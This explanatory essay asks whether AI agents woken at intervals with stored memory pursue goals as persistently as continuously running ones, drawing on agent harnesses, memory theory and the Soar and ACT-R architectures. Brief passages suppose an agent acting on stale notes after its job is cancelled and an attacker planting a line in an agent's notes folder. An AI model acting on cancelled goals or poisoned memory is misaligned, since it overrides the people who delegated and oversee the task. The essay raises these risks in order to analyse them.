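# Does an AI agent woken at intervals, with memory, pursue goals as persistently as one that runs continuously?

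## Two ways of running an agent, and what it means for a goal to persist

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. A language model takes in text and produces more text, and the software lets it use tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. Some agents run continuously from the first instruction to the result. Others work in short bursts, each started by a timer or an incoming message. In each burst, the agent reads the notes it stored last time, acts, writes new notes and stops until the next signal.

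Whether an agent runs continuously or wakes at intervals hardly matters for a task that takes minutes, but over weeks, an agent that starts afresh every half hour may not stick to its assignment as steadily as one that never stops. How steadily agents stick to their assignments affects how useful they are and how easily people can redirect or halt them.

In an invented but ordinary case, a small manufacturer buys its packaging from one supplier under a contract that runs out in three weeks. The purchasing manager asks an agent to renew it for no more than $50,000 a year. The agent can read and send email, open the contracts folder and place orders. A timer starts it every 30 minutes, so it will start about a thousand times before the contract runs out, usually with no new reply to read. Renewing the contract is the agent's goal, and the spending limit is a *constraint*, a rule about how the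 agent may work or what it must not do.

### From a single call to an agent

Each use of a language model is a *model call*, in which the model receives text, produces text and retains nothing afterwards. The *harness* is the software that turns these calls into an agent. It calls the model, runs its tools, stores its notes and schedules the next call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool request, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop continues until a reply contains no tool request, and a single user request can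 lead to hundreds of tool calls. Older cognitive architectures have a similar loop, the decision cycle, in which the system takes in information, selects one action and applies it.

The text the model receives in a call is its *context*, and a series of calls that share one growing context is a *run*. A run cannot grow forever, because every model has a *context window*. OpenAI's *Conversation state* defines the window as the maximum number of tokens (short pieces of text) in one request, including input, output and reasoning tokens.

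### One wake-up, step by step

Paperclip is a product for running a group of agents as if they were the staff of a company. According to Paperclip's *Agents*, each agent works in short bursts called heartbeats, and between them it uses no budget, holds no context in memory and takes no action.

Paperclip's *Heartbeats & Routines* lists four triggers for a heartbeat: a timer, a new assignment or comment, a manual request, and a scheduled routine that creates a task and assigns it to the agent. Paperclip then launches the agent's software and passes it details such as the agent's identity, the reason for the wake-up and the task that caused it. The harness also loads an instruction file with the agent's job description. A second file can hold a checklist for every heartbeat. The default checklist for the lead agent, the "CEO", includes reading the day's plan from memory and fetching assigned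 tasks.

Under Paperclip's *Heartbeat protocol*, the agent takes those tasks already in progress before new ones, and skips any blocked task it cannot unblock. It must claim a task before starting, so that no two agents work on it, and then read the comments and parent tasks to learn why it exists. The agent does the work and marks the task as done, or marks it as blocked and notes who could unblock it. If it leaves something unfinished, it must write a comment before it exits. The CEO's checklist also includes copying lasting facts into memory. After the agent exits, Paperclip stores a record of the run with its output and cost.

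The supplier agent goes through the same steps. At 10:30 the timer fires and the harness loads the job description, the spending limit and a note: "Supplier quoted $54,000 on Monday. Offered $48,000. Waiting." The inbox contains a reply from the supplier, who now asks for $51,500. The model drafts a message offering a two-year commitment in return for a lower price, and the harness sends it. The model then adds a line to the notes, and the run ends. At 11:00 a new run begins, and the two-year offer is available to the model only if it appears in the notes or the sent folder.

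In this arrangement, the goal is stored in the task record, the reason for it in the parent task, and the progress in comments and notes. The model retains none of these between heartbeats. Even the preference for unfinished work comes from a written rule in the harness. If the agent skips the closing comment, it still has the goal on the next run but has to work out its progress from whatever traces it can find.

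*Persistent memory* means files and databases that remain after a run ends and that the next run can read. A *wake-up*, in the strict sense, is the start of a new run, with a fresh context, by a timer or an event. A *periodic agent* works in separate runs linked only by what it has stored. Such an agent is simple to build. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a popular version, the "Ralph loop", a short script that takes the next unfinished task from a list, builds a prompt from the task and the notes, calls the agent, runs the tests, appends the outcome to a progress file, and starts again.

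Developers have practical reasons for stopping and starting agents. Those Paperclip gives include controlling costs, having a clean point at which to pause an agent, and keeping a separate log for each burst of work. But five agents that wake every five minutes produce sixty runs an hour, most of them with nothing to do, so Paperclip ships new agents with the timer off and lets new work wake them.

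### A continuous agent also consists of separate calls

A *continuous agent* works in one unbroken run and keeps its context from step to step. But the model inside it, like the supplier agent's, retains nothing between requests. Bolin explains that every request Codex sends is stateless, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time, with the old prompt as the exact beginning of the new one. The provider can reuse its earlier computation on that beginning, which saves money and time but gives the model no additional information.

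Anthropic's interface for its Claude models follows the same rule. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* has the developer send the full history with every request, and the developer can write some of the earlier replies instead of using Claude's. Any continuity the model shows across calls comes from reading this transcript. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer to store the conversation on their own servers. Anthropic's version, still in beta, expires five minutes after the last request. OpenAI lets developers chain each response to the one before, but it still bills all the earlier text as input because the model has to process it again.

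The two designs therefore differ in the text that the next model call receives. A continuous supplier agent's next call would include every email, failed attempt and tool result so far. Codex even returns the model's earlier reasoning to it, in encrypted form. The periodic agent has to rebuild its context from its notes and whatever it looks up.

An agent can sleep between turns and still be continuous in the sense that matters here, and several products let the user choose whether each wake-up continues the same session or starts a fresh one. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* compares two timers in the company's Hermes agent. One fires inside the current conversation with everything still in the context, and the other opens a fresh, isolated session at each tick. An agent on the first timer is continuous even if it is idle for ten minutes at a stretch. OpenClaw, another agent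 system, has a default interval of 30 minutes, the same as the supplier agent's. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, these turns run in the agent's main session unless the user asks for a fresh one each time. Paperclip is also a mixed case. Its *How agents work* explains that the software saves the state of the session after each run and restores it at the next wake-up, so its agents are periodic in the strict sense only when that saved session is missing or somebody has reset it.

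A full context does not always help. By default, each OpenClaw heartbeat prompt includes an instruction not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats". The developers evidently thought that an agent with its whole history in context might take up old tasks that nobody wanted done any more.

*Compaction* is a middle course between keeping a context and rebuilding it. It replaces a context that has grown too long with something shorter so the run can continue. Codex does this automatically once the conversation passes a set length. According to Bolin, an early version asked the model for a summary and used it as the new starting text, while the current version substitutes a shorter list of items, including an encrypted digest of the earlier conversation. Osmani reports that Anthropic found summaries insufficient for very long jobs and switched to full resets, in which the harness ends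 the session and rebuilds it from a structured handoff file, so the "continuous" job becomes a series of fresh starts. A supplier agent that watched its inbox without a break for three weeks would probably go through many compactions, and it would take experiments to find out what is lost at each one.

### Goal persistence as behaviour

*Goal persistence* means continuing to act towards a goal through interruptions, distractions and setbacks until the agent reaches it, finds it impossible, or learns that the person who set it has withdrawn it. Because persistence is defined by behaviour alone, an experimenter can test it. The experimenter could kill the supplier agent's process while it is writing a counter-offer and see whether the next run finishes the job, or make emails to the sales contact bounce and see whether the agent finds another way to reach the firm. Filling the inbox with requests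 unrelated to packaging would test whether the agent gets distracted. Finally, the manager could write that the company has chosen a different supplier, to test whether the agent stops sending emails.

That last test counts as much as the others. An agent that keeps negotiating after the cancellation has failed to register that the goal is gone, and this shouldn't be counted as extra persistence. *Goal drift* is a different failure, in which the agent's behaviour departs, gradually or suddenly, from the goal it was given, as when the supplier agent moves from renewing the contract to surveying packaging prices in general. Constraints need a separate test, because an agent could pass all four trials, sign at $58,000, and still have broken the only rule the manager cared about.

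Some harnesses already build in parts of this definition. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a feature of the coding tool Claude Code in which the user states a condition for the agent to meet. After each turn, a second, smaller model reads the conversation and returns one of three verdicts: not yet met, met, or impossible. The user can clear the goal at any time. When a session resumes after a break, Claude Code restores a goal that was still active, but not one that the agent has achieved or the user has cleared. The second model runs no checks of its own and judges only what has appeared in the conversation, so it might accept an unfounded report that the contract is signed.

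Codex has a similar command. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* advises users to state what the agent should achieve, what it must leave alone, how it should prove progress and when it should stop, and to have it keep a short progress log. Willison noted in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026) that the feature seems to work mainly through prompts that the harness inserts at the end of each turn. If so, an agent that runs continuously also gets reminders of its goal from outside the model, much as the periodic agent does from its task record.

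Persistence in this sense is therefore a property of the whole system. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats the model, the harness, the environment and the person or institution that delegates the task as one unit of analysis. Persistence does not depend on consciousness or personal identity. Paperclip lets an owner switch an agent to a different model in its settings. If a new model took over the supplier agent's notes on Wednesday and got the contract signed on Friday, the goal persisted, whether or not it was still the same agent.

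A schedule is also not the same as a goal. Paperclip's *Debug a stuck heartbeat* describes an agent with a timer and an empty inbox, which repeatedly wakes, finds nothing and exits within seconds. Claude Code has separate commands for goals and schedules. One works towards a condition. The other, described in Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, repeats a prompt at an interval. If the interval is fixed, it runs until the user cancels it or seven days have passed, regardless of what it has accomplished. A supplier agent that sent the same email every 30 minutes would keep to its schedule but fail the test with the bounced address.

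The kind of assignment also matters. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a long-horizon task, which ends when its one objective is resolved, from a long-lived setting, in which an agent serves many objectives and the service continues after each one. Renewing one contract is a long-horizon task, and anyone can check whether the agent stopped when it should have. "Look after our suppliers" has no such end point, and the agent may have to work out for itself what needs doing next.

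### What else can persist

A goal is one of several things that can outlast a run. Zhu and Cai divide persistence into six kinds, and the supplier agent may have any combination of them.

| Kind | What lasts | In the supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The conversation, from turn to turn | The exchange in which the manager explained the job |
| Task | Work that can pause and resume | The open record "renew packaging contract" |
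| Episodic memory | Stored observations and reflections | A note that the sales contact answers before noon |
| Skill | Procedures learned on earlier tasks | A script that checks a quote against last year's invoices |
| Environmental | Changes in the world outside the agent's view | The counter-offer in the supplier's inbox |
| Authority | Credentials and permission to act | The right to place orders on the company's account |

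A periodic agent that loses its entire conversation can still have the task record. If it loses its notes too, it can work out much of what happened from its sent emails. The supplier will hold the company to an offer even if the agent has forgotten making it.

Zhu and Cai treat lasting permissions as a different risk from lasting memory. An agent that can repeatedly change live systems may run into new policies or outdated assumptions, so they call for explicit conditions for renewing its authority, a way to revoke it, budget limits, checkpoints and audit records. The concern already applies to ordinary products such as the scheduled cloud routines that Anthropic offers for Claude Code, which run without asking anyone for approval along the way. If the manager cancels the renewal but leaves the agent's purchasing rights in place, the agent could find an old note on a later run, miss the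 cancellation and place a $50,000 order.

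## Why stored memory can replace continuous running, and under what conditions

The model retains nothing between calls in either design, so a periodic agent should be able to match a continuous one if its notes supply everything the continuous agent would have used from its context. A short proof makes this precise, and each of its assumptions corresponds to a way real agents can fail.

### The equivalence argument

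Let *s* be the internal state of a continuous agent, which for the supplier agent means everything in its context. When an observation *o* arrives, such as an email, the agent takes an action *a* and moves to a new state *s′*:

*a = h(s, o)*

*s′ = g(s, o)*

A periodic agent has no *s* that lasts from one wake-up to the next. It has a store *m* and a fixed function *f*, made up of the model and the harness, which turns an observation and a store into an action and a new store:

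*(a, m′) = f(o, m)*

Suppose some encoding *e* writes any state into the store, so that *m = e(s)*, and some reading *d* recovers it, so that *d(m) = s*. Now build the periodic agent so that at each wake-up it recovers the state, does what the continuous agent would do, and writes down the result:

*f(o, m) = ( h(d(m), o), e(g(d(m), o)) )*

The proof is by induction. At the start, *m = e(s)*. When the first observation arrives, the periodic agent recovers *s*, so it takes the same action as the continuous agent, *h(s, o)*, and its new store is *e(s′)*, which again encodes the continuous agent's state. Since both agents have taken the same action in the same environment, they receive the same next observation, and the step repeats. They therefore behave identically for any number of wake-ups. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, in which case the two agents have the same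 probability of taking each action.

An agent built on a language model can always store the state it needs to resume, because that state is mostly text. Saving the whole transcript and loading it at the next wake-up is enough. The context window also limits the size of the state. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context is computationally equivalent to a finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed number of states as inputs arrive. There are a huge number of possible contexts, but a file no longer than the window can record the current one.

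Stored memory can take a different form from the context. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) converts an agent with a memory into another mathematical form and back, and obtains a different policy that behaves identically.

### What the store has to contain

Saving every word takes a lot of resources, and a long job outgrows the context window anyway. The proof also works for a summary of *s*, as long as the summary determines the agent's action and, together with the next observation, determines the next summary. A note containing only "send the two-year offer" would determine the supplier agent's next action, but it would not help the agent judge the reply.

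Researchers have studied such summaries for decades using the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. In this model, the agent's actions affect the state of the world, but the agent receives only partial signals of that state. The best action can depend on the entire history of signals and actions, but the agent can replace that history with a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. Suppose the supplier agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the supplier will accept $50,000. It then receives a friendly reply, of a kind that a willing supplier sends 80% of the time and an unwilling one 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of acceptance rises to about 67%. If nothing else about the reply matters, the agent can store this probability and delete the email.

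A summary that loses nothing relevant in this way is a *sufficient statistic*. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives the formal condition that the probabilities of the world's states given the summary must equal their probabilities given the complete history. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) credits the result that belief states are sufficient statistics to Åström in 1965 and to Smallwood and Sondik in 1973. It also defines a *finite-state controller* as an agent with a fixed set of memory states, a rule for choosing an action based on the memory state and the observation, and a rule for choosing the next memory state. Such a controller is the periodic agent's function *f* with a limit on the size of *m*.

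The memory can also sit outside the agent. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, compare this to making a grocery list or leaving a book by the door. Their agent reacts only to what it currently observes, which includes a few memory bits that it can set and clear. In one of their problems, a cart that cannot see whether it is loaded has to drive back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point. It needs only one bit, which it sets at the unloading point and clears at the loading point. The cart drives right while the bit is set and left while it is clear.

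*The act of remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition under which stored memory can replace the full history. Suppose an agent can write to its memory in a way that guarantees different contents for any two histories that end in the same observation but call for different belief states. Then the best policy that uses only the current observation and the memory performs as well as the best policy that uses the whole history.

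For many tasks, the agent needs to store very little. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) treats two histories as equivalent if every possible future input requires the same output after both. The memory then only has to record which group of equivalent histories the agent's own history belongs to, which takes log₂ *N* bits for *N* groups. In the paper's example, an agent has explored a timezone bug in one of six ways and now only has to name the file to edit and choose between two date formats. The six histories lead to four different answers, so two bits are enough.

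An agent that can tolerate a small loss can forget more. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) proves that, for a given question, a group of histories can share one memory state at a small loss exactly when one action is nearly the best for all of them. The agent can forget whether the supplier quoted $54,000 by email or by phone, because its next offer would be the same either way. But it needs to remember whether it has already offered $48,000, since that affects the next offer even if the two histories are otherwise almost alike.

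An agent with too little memory makes errors that no strategy can prevent. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, calculate the error rate for an agent that tracks an object around a ring of *K* positions. At each step a sensor reports either the object's position or only its last movement, and a movement is useful only to an agent that remembers where the object was. With *B* bits of memory, where 2^*B* divides *K* and the sensor never fails, even the best agent errs on a fraction 1 − 2^*B*/*K* of the movement-only steps. For 16 positions, the error rate is 75% with two bits and zero with four. Kutay and colleagues also warn against keeping only the latest part of the history, since the most recent items are not always the ones that matter for decisions. An agent that did this could lose its assignment, which is often the oldest item in its transcript.

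In these decision problems the goal is a fixed reward function, so it can be built into the policy. A general-purpose language model works towards whatever goal is in its context, so the supplier agent's store has to include the assignment, the spending limit and any news that the manager has withdrawn the job. Tendencies trained into the model's weights do not need to be stored, because they are part of *f* and return at every wake-up.

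The agent also has to write its notes before it knows what it will need. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) models this with two people. One has seen the history and sends the other a single message of limited length. The other has to use it to answer a question that the sender did not know in advance. The paper proves that the shortest adequate summary is exactly as long as the shortest adequate message. A few lines may therefore be enough to renew one contract, but a goal like "look after our suppliers" needs a much fuller record, because almost any old detail could matter later.

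A language model can learn to write an adequate summary, at least for some tasks. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to solve mathematics problems in chunks of 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the software deleted the context and started a new one with the original question and the last few thousand tokens of reasoning. Reasoning for up to 24,000 tokens in total, the model matched or beat a version trained to reason for the same length without resets. The result covers short resets within a single problem, where nothing in the world changes between chunks. The software also supplied the question each time, so the model never had to carry its goal forward itself.

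### Five conditions, and what breaks them

Stored memory can replace continuous running only if the memory is complete, the agent reads and writes it accurately, nothing else edits it, the same model runs at every wake-up, and the gap in time does no harm.

Storage is incomplete whenever the next run needs something that the last one did not save. This happens, for example, when a run crashes before writing its closing note. A half-completed web form, a program still running in the background, or reasoning that the harness discards can also be part of *s* but missing from *m*. Mehrotra and colleagues tested such a gap by withholding an earlier result that four models needed. On the affected steps, the models answered correctly 11.3% of the time on average. Restoring the result raised accuracy to 100%, while adding irrelevant text of the same length instead gave 0%. The missing information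 therefore caused the errors, as the equivalence argument predicts.

An inaccurate record can harm an agent more than having no record. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a simulated agent that has to press a button to switch off gravity before it can reach a cookie. If it records "gravity off" too early, it heads straight for the cookie and gravity pulls it down. Likewise, a supplier agent that writes "contract renewed" before anyone has signed would stop negotiating. Rewriting can also introduce such errors into a memory that was correct at first. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), one stored memory turned a woman's future plan to build an academy into the statement that she was already building it. Toro Icarte and colleagues propose a memory that accepts only observations the agent has made, so it cannot record an event that has not happened. The supplier agent would then save the supplier's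 email itself instead of a description of it.

An agent can recall the wrong fact even when its stored memory is complete and correct. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested a memory system that keeps the entire raw history and searches it for passages. As similar entries accumulated, the agent increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else, and it rarely declined to answer. A supplier agent that deals with six packaging firms could, for example, quote the wrong firm's price.

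Outside edits to stored memory break the equivalence between a periodic agent and a continuous one, because the periodic agent treats whatever it finds there as its own past. A colleague who tidies the notes folder, another agent that shares the file, or an attacker who plants a line in it can change the agent's state without its noticing. A continuous agent's transcript can also be edited, but a shared folder is usually easier to reach. Sometimes the divergence is intended, as when a manager replaces the goal in the file to change what the agent pursues.

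If a different model runs at the next wake-up, *f* changes, and the new model may interpret the same notes differently or keep different things when it rewrites them. At session 30 of 50, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained the memory, and compared the results with runs that kept the old model. The change barely affected memory systems that store passages for later retrieval. Several systems in which the model rewrites the memory as it goes lost facts they would have kept with the old model, and a stronger model sometimes lost more than the weaker one it replaced. Replacing the model is therefore safest when the new one only has to read the memory, not rewrite it.

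The gap in time matters because the proof assumes that both agents receive the same observations. If the supplier sends an offer at 10:31 that expires at 10:45, a continuous agent watching the inbox could accept it, but a periodic agent that wakes at 11:00 cannot, however good its notes are. Its notes also describe the world as it was at 10:30, though it can allow for this by dating its entries and checking anything that may have changed.

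### The arithmetic of loss

Whether small failures of these conditions add up over many wake-ups depends on how the agent stores its goal. The probabilities below are illustrative, not measurements of any system.

Suppose the supplier agent rewrites its goal at the end of every run, along with the rest of its notes, and the goal survives each rewrite with probability 0.99. If the rewrites are independent and a lost goal never comes back, the goal survives *n* wake-ups with probability 0.99^*n*. An agent that wakes every half hour wakes 48 times a day and 336 times a week.

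| Chance of surviving one rewrite | After 48 wake-ups (a day) | After 336 (a week) | After 1,008 (three weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 0.9999 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

If each rewrite of the agent's memory had a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the agent would almost certainly lose the goal before the contract ran out. At 99.9%, it would still be more likely than not to lose it by then.

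Now suppose the goal is in a file that the agent reads at every wake-up and never changes. If it misreads the file 1% of the time, its probability of having the right goal is 0.99 at both the first wake-up and the thousandth, because a misreading leaves the file intact. The effects of misreadings can still accumulate, since the agent would misread its goal about three times a week and could sign a $58,000 contract on one of those occasions.

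Some agents fall between these two cases because they sometimes lose the goal but can recover it, for example from the task record or their sent emails. Suppose an agent loses the goal with probability 0.01 per wake-up and recovers a lost one with probability 0.2, and let *x* be the long-run share of wake-ups at which it holds the goal. Losses and recoveries balance in the long run, so 0.01*x* = 0.2(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. A loss lasts five wake-ups on average, or two and a half hours. If the chance of recovery is 0.02, the share falls to 67%, and if it is zero, the agent eventually loses the goal permanently.

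Recovery therefore makes a great difference, but the agent has to consult a second source that the faulty rewrite has not changed. In 88 trials by Mehrotra and colleagues, a model had to choose which earlier results to read to reconstruct a missing one. It succeeded in 69 trials, always with the minimum number of reads, and stopped too soon in the other 19. An agent with a plausible but wrong goal may never check the second source.

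A fixed file suits the goal better than the record of progress, because the goal seldom changes and the record changes at every wake-up. An agent can record progress by adding new entries and leaving the old ones alone. Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AMBER* that an agent that overwrites its memory has to preserve each fact through every later rewrite, whereas a memory that only grows keeps each fact automatically. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that rewriting in place was the most damaging single step in its comparison of update methods. But adding entries makes the record longer, and similar entries can keep the agent from finding the right one.

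A constant loss rate is a strong assumption. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent's chance of failing is the same for each further minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. This gives the same exponential decline as the table, with a half-life of 69 wake-ups in the 0.99 case. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), later analyses found that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and Ord has changed his view accordingly. But the same paper argues that such data cannot show whether the rate falls because agents become steadier during a task or because tasks differ in difficulty. The distinction affects any forecast of how many goals survive. If half of all goals never get lost and the other half survive each rewrite with probability 0.98, the average loss at the first rewrite is still 1%, but half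 of the goals survive the week instead of 3%.

The same arithmetic applies to a continuous agent that compacts its context. Tirmazi and colleagues note that each compaction works on the output of the one before, so it can only discard more information. If a continuous supplier agent compacted its context 20 times in three weeks, and the goal had a 0.99 probability of surviving each compaction, the probability that the agent still had the goal at the end would be 0.82. That is far higher than for a periodic agent that rewrites its goal a thousand times, but lower than for one that rereads a fixed file.

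## Decision cycles and goal stacks in Soar and ACT-R

A goal usually has subgoals. To renew a contract, an agent may first have to bring down a price, and to do that it may have to look something up. If it stops halfway, its notes have to record several unfinished goals and how they depend on one another. Researchers were building programs with nested goals decades before language models. The two oldest and most widely used designs, Soar and ACT-R, show in detail what keeps a goal active from one step to the next.

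Soar and ACT-R are *cognitive architectures*, which *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) defines as the task-independent infrastructure that learns, encodes and applies an agent's knowledge to produce behaviour. The architecture supplies the memories and the processing loop, and a programmer adds the knowledge for a particular job, so Soar can fly a simulated aircraft or solve a Sudoku without changes to its architecture. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2021), Soar's main purpose is to build general AI agents and ACT-R's is to model human behaviour, though researchers have used each for both.

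Both architectures have a *working memory*, which holds the current situation, the agent's goals and its intermediate results. Long-term knowledge is stored separately, with if-then rules for acting in *procedural memory* and facts and experiences in *declarative memory*. The rules respond only to what is in working memory, so a goal in declarative memory has no effect on behaviour until something retrieves it.

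### Soar's decision cycle

Soar acts by choosing and applying *operators*, which can be internal steps, such as adding two numbers, or external ones, such as moving a robot forward. It does this in a decision cycle with five phases. Suppose the supplier agent ran on Soar and had just received the email asking for $51,500.

In the input phase, the email enters working memory, along with anything the agent has just retrieved from long-term memory.

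In the elaboration phase, every rule that matches the contents of working memory fires, many of them in parallel. One rule might conclude that the price is over the limit. Others then propose operators, such as making a counter-offer or asking the manager for more money, and others rate these proposals. The phase ends when the rules make no further additions or withdrawals.

Next, in operator selection, a fixed procedure compares the ratings and picks one operator. In the application phase, the rules for that operator carry it out by changing working memory. Here they might place a reply in the buffer for outgoing email and record that the agent has replied. The output phase sends the email, and the cycle returns to input.

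Conclusions from the elaboration phase last only while their conditions hold. If the supplier drops the price to $49,000, the conclusion that the price is over the limit disappears without a rule to delete it. Changes from the application phase stay until another operator undoes them. Soar has no predefined structure for goals, so the assignment to renew the contract is data that the rules test. It guides behaviour as long as it remains in working memory.

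### Impasses and the goal stack

Soar reaches an *impasse* when its rules do not determine what to do next. This can happen when no rule proposes an operator, or when several operators are available and their ratings don't show which is best. It can also happen when Soar selects an operator that no rule can carry out directly, such as the abstract operator "renew the contract", which takes many smaller steps.

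Soar responds to an impasse by creating a *substate*, a new part of working memory linked to the state above it. The same decision cycle runs there, with its own proposals and choices, and its rules can read everything in the higher states. If the substate reaches an impasse too, Soar creates another one below it. These states work as a *goal stack*, a last-in, first-out list in which the newest subgoal controls behaviour and the older ones wait. In Laird's example, a robot's task of moving a block breaks down into picking it up and putting it down, and each of these breaks down into movements of the arm and gripper. The breakdown depends on what the agent knows at the time, rather than following a fixed plan.

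A substate ends as soon as a new decision becomes possible in a state above it. Soar keeps the changes that the substate made to higher states, called results, and deletes everything else in it. A substate can end because the agent solved the problem or because of an outside event. In another of Laird's examples, an agent building a tower cannot choose between several blocks, so Soar opens a substate to decide. A person then takes away all the blocks but one. Only one proposal remains, so Soar selects it and deletes the substate, including its unfinished reasoning.

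Soar can also compile the reasoning in a substate into a new rule that prevents the same impasse in future. The method for achieving the subgoal then remains in long-term memory after the subgoal is gone.

### ACT-R's goal buffer

ACT-R's working memory is much smaller. It is a fixed set of *buffers*, each holding at most one *chunk*, a small record with named slots. Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, describe a goal buffer that tracks internal state during problem solving, a retrieval buffer that holds the latest item from declarative memory, and others for vision and movement. On each cycle, ACT-R compares its rules, called productions, with the buffers' contents and fires one that matches. That production can change a buffer or send a request to another part of the system, for example to retrieve a fact. The parts work in parallel, but ACT-R fires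 only one production and retrieves only one memory at a time.

An example model in the *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial* (2011) counts from 2 to 4. The goal buffer holds a chunk with the start and end numbers, and declarative memory holds facts such as "3 follows 2". The first production reads the goal and, at 50 milliseconds, requests the fact about 2, which arrives at 100 milliseconds. At 150 milliseconds, a second production outputs "2", changes the current number in the goal to 3 and requests the next fact. It fires again for 3 at 250 milliseconds. At 300 milliseconds, a third production outputs "4" and clears the goal buffer, and the model stops.

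ACT-R's goal buffer holds only one chunk, so a model that turns to a subgoal has to store the parent goal elsewhere. In his comparison, Laird notes that ACT-R's limits lead to heavy use of declarative memory for intermediate structures. ACT-R therefore has to retrieve a suspended goal, whereas Soar keeps it on its stack. Psychological evidence suggests that people do not have a perfect goal stack either.

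The 50-millisecond cycle is an assumption about the human mind. Anderson and colleagues note that several architectures, including Soar, arrived at the same estimate. As software, Soar can run hundreds or thousands of times faster than the human timescale.

### What carries a goal from one cycle to the next

Cognition in both architectures thus proceeds in discrete steps, about 20 a second at the assumed human pace. Laird reports that some Soar agents have run for 30 days without interruption, which would be about 52 million cycles at that pace. A goal can last that long because working memory persists between cycles, so the rules can match the goal each time. Discrete steps alone are therefore no reason to expect an agent to lose its goal.

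A decision cycle corresponds more closely to a single model call and the tool action that follows it than to a wake-up, with the context as working memory. Soar's working memory persists between cycles, but a periodic agent's context disappears at the end of a run. Such an agent resembles a Soar or ACT-R agent that loses its working memory every 30 minutes and keeps only its long-term memories.

If a crash erased the counting model's buffers at 200 milliseconds, the model would stop counting. It would still have all its counting facts, but each of its productions tests the goal buffer, so none could fire. The original goal, to count from 2 to 4, is also in declarative memory, but none of the productions in the example retrieves it. Even if one did, the model would start again at 2, because the stored goal contains no record of progress.

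A Soar agent would have more stored information to use. Its episodic memory automatically saves a snapshot of the top state after every decision, but not of the substates. Its semantic memory, which stores general facts, can also hold long-term goals, but only if the agent deliberately puts them there. A rule must place a cue in working memory to retrieve anything from either memory. The agent therefore needs at least one rule that responds to a nearly empty working memory by looking for an unfinished task. In a periodic agent, the harness does this job when it loads the instruction file and the task record before the first model call.

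### Interrupting the supplier agent

Suppose the supplier agent has three goals open at 10:30. The first is to renew the contract for no more than $50,000 a year. The supplier wants $51,500, so the second is to get a lower price in return for a two-year commitment. That offer has to state a quantity, so the third is to work out how many boxes the company uses in a year by adding up last year's 12 monthly invoices. The agent has added seven, for a total of 84,000 boxes, when the run crashes. To resume at the right level, the next run needs the following record.

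| Level | Goal | Why it is open | Progress | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Renew the contract for at most $50,000 a year | The manager asked for it | Latest quote: $51,500 | Packaging for the company |
| 2 | Get a lower price for a two-year commitment | The quote is over the limit | Offer not yet sent | A price the agent can accept |
| 3 | Find the number of boxes used in a year | The offer has to state a quantity | 7 of 12 invoices, 84,000 boxes | The quantity in the offer |

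If only the first row survives, the agent can probably rebuild the rest. It sees a quote over the limit and looks for a way to lower it, but it may choose a different way and has to start on the invoices again. If only the third row survives, the agent can finish the sum but does not know what the number is for. An ordinary to-do list of all three goals would still leave out how they are connected, so the agent might treat counting boxes as a separate assignment.

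The agent needs to save only part of its working memory. It needs the running total and the place it had reached, because otherwise it would have to repeat the steps that produced them. It does not need to save the fact that $51,500 is more than $50,000, because it can work that out again, just as Soar's elaboration rules would.

### Stale subgoals

Now suppose the supplier wrote at 10:50 to accept $49,500. An agent that goes straight back to the lowest goal on its stack will finish adding up the invoices and then offer a two-year commitment for a discount it no longer needs. Its second and third goals are stale, meaning they still control its behaviour although the reasons for them have lapsed. The agent can avoid this by checking the "why" column from the top down before it resumes. A long gap between runs leaves more time for goals to become stale, but an agent that never stops can have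 the same problem.

Wray and Laird (2003), in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, studied the problem in Soar agents that ran continuously. In one example, a simulated fighter pilot counts the aircraft nearby, finds its side outnumbered and begins a defensive attack. An enemy plane then flees. The sides are now equal, and the pilot should switch to an offensive attack. But it stored its count as a lasting result, so the count stays the same and the pilot continues the defensive attack.

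A programmer can write a rule that corrects the count when a plane leaves, but would need such a rule for every way a change at one level can invalidate a result at another. TacAir-Soar, the system that controlled these pilots, had more than 450 subtasks, sometimes stacked more than ten deep. Wray and Laird found that writing the rules took a great deal of time and that the agents still failed in ways that were hard to understand or reproduce.

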